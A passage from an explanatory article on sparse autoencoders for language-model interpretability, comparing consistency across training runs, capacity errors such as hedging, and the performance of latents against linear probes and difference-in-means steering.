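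Consistency also separated trained models from random ones better than automated interpretation did. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents collapsed, but descriptions of the latents could still get high scores. A soft-frozen decoder should also fail a consistency test, because if two runs each turn a different starting direction by 37 degrees towards the same feature, the resulting latents have a cosine similarity of only $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$.

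In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared the usual scores with consistency more directly. They trained dictionaries on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and matched their latents with those of a dictionary trained on 500 million. For BatchTopK on Gemma-2-2B, the share of latents with a close match was 2%, 17% and 29%, respectively. Yet reconstruction was close to the reference at 25 million tokens, and one-latent probing and TPP changed little between the smallest and largest amounts of data. The other scores rose and fell without a clear pattern. Two dictionaries can therefore score about equally well even when most of their latents differ.

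### Consistent but wrong

Agreement between runs cannot prove that features are correct, because some capacity errors are systematic. In the earlier example with two features and one active latent per input, the error is lowest when a latent tilts by 17 degrees towards the second feature. Every successful run would learn this same mixed direction, so the dictionaries would agree. Absorption could be just as repeatable if the same common words get their own latents each time. An L0 that is too high is easier to detect by comparing runs, because many different mixtures then reconstruct equally well and each run may learn a different one.

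Results from GPT-2 fit this pattern. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised $k$ from 32 to 80, the share of stable latents fell from 62% to 50% and that of unstable ones rose from 5% to 12%. Choosing $k$ by consistency alone would therefore favour the lowest value, where hedging should be worst. Song and colleagues report that consistency on synthetic data fell when $k$ was either too low or too high. But their features occurred together only by chance, so there was no correlation to make every run learn the same mixture.

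The wrong width also reduced consistency in their synthetic tests.

| Latents | Features | MCC with true features | MCC between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 80 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 80 | 800 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

A dictionary with too many latents can contain nearly all the right features and still look inconsistent, because the surplus latents differ from run to run. Paulo and Belrose likewise found less overlap in wider dictionaries. A low consistency score could therefore mean that a dictionary is too wide, is too narrow or has too high an L0.

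The studies also differ on which design is most consistent. Song and colleagues found that TopK and BatchTopK did best on Pythia-160M and that the older L1 design suffered from many latents that rarely fired. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with the L1 penalty than with TopK, and so did Gerasimov and colleagues. In the GPT-2 study, 81% of L1 latents were stable, compared with 52% for TopK at a similar L0, but the L1 dictionary explained less variance (83% compared with 89%).

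### Comparison with simpler methods

Another test is whether latents do a job better than simpler tools. Someone with labelled examples of a concept can train a classifier on the raw activation vectors, without an autoencoder. The encoder computes its latents from the same vectors, so the latents contain no information that the vectors lack. With enough examples, a classifier trained on the vectors should do at least as well as one trained on the latents.

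Classifiers trained on latents should do better than classifiers trained on activation vectors when the examples are few or mislabelled, or when the test texts differ from the training texts. A good dictionary would limit the classifier to meaningful directions, making it less likely to learn accidental patterns. Kantamneni and colleagues tested these conditions, and ordinary logistic regression on the activation vectors still did better.

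For steering, Chanin points to AxBench, a 2025 benchmark from Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues. Changing latents worked less well on it than asking for the concept in the prompt or using difference in means. Difference in means steers with the average activation vector of texts that contain the concept, minus the average for texts that don't. Also in 2025, Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported similarly disappointing results on a safety-relevant probing task and said they would give sparse autoencoder research a lower priority. Google still released Gemma Scope 2 later that year.

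These comparisons involve concepts that someone already knew to look for, so they do not test whether a dictionary can reveal a concept nobody had thought of, which a supervised classifier cannot do. But they are hard to dismiss as benchmark noise, because they measure success at a task rather than an indirect sign of quality.

Capacity errors could explain part of the gap in detection, as they did for single latents in the first-letter experiments. But a classifier that combines several latents can correct for much of their effect, so capacity errors are a weaker explanation when such classifiers also perform worse.

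Results from 2026 are mixed. The changes that nearly matched supervised probes on SynthSAEBench added no latents, so better training can matter more than extra width, at least on synthetic data. But Ghosh and colleagues found that most of the latents changed with more data while probing scores hardly moved, which suggests that better features might not raise those scores much.

For steering, hedging looks like an obvious culprit because it puts other features into a latent's direction. But difference in means has the same flaw. Suppose feature 2 has strength 1 and appears on 20% of texts with feature 1 and on 10% of texts without it. The difference between the two averages is then

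$$\mathbf{f}_1 + (0.20 - 0.10)\,\mathbf{f}_2$$

The earlier estimate predicts this same mixture for a hedged latent when feature 2 has no latent of its own. Difference in means mixes in every correlated feature, while hedging should mix in only those that the dictionary doesn't represent separately. If difference in means steers better anyway, hedging is unlikely to be the main reason. The choice of latent is a more likely explanation, since a latent that detects a concept in the input may have little effect on the output.
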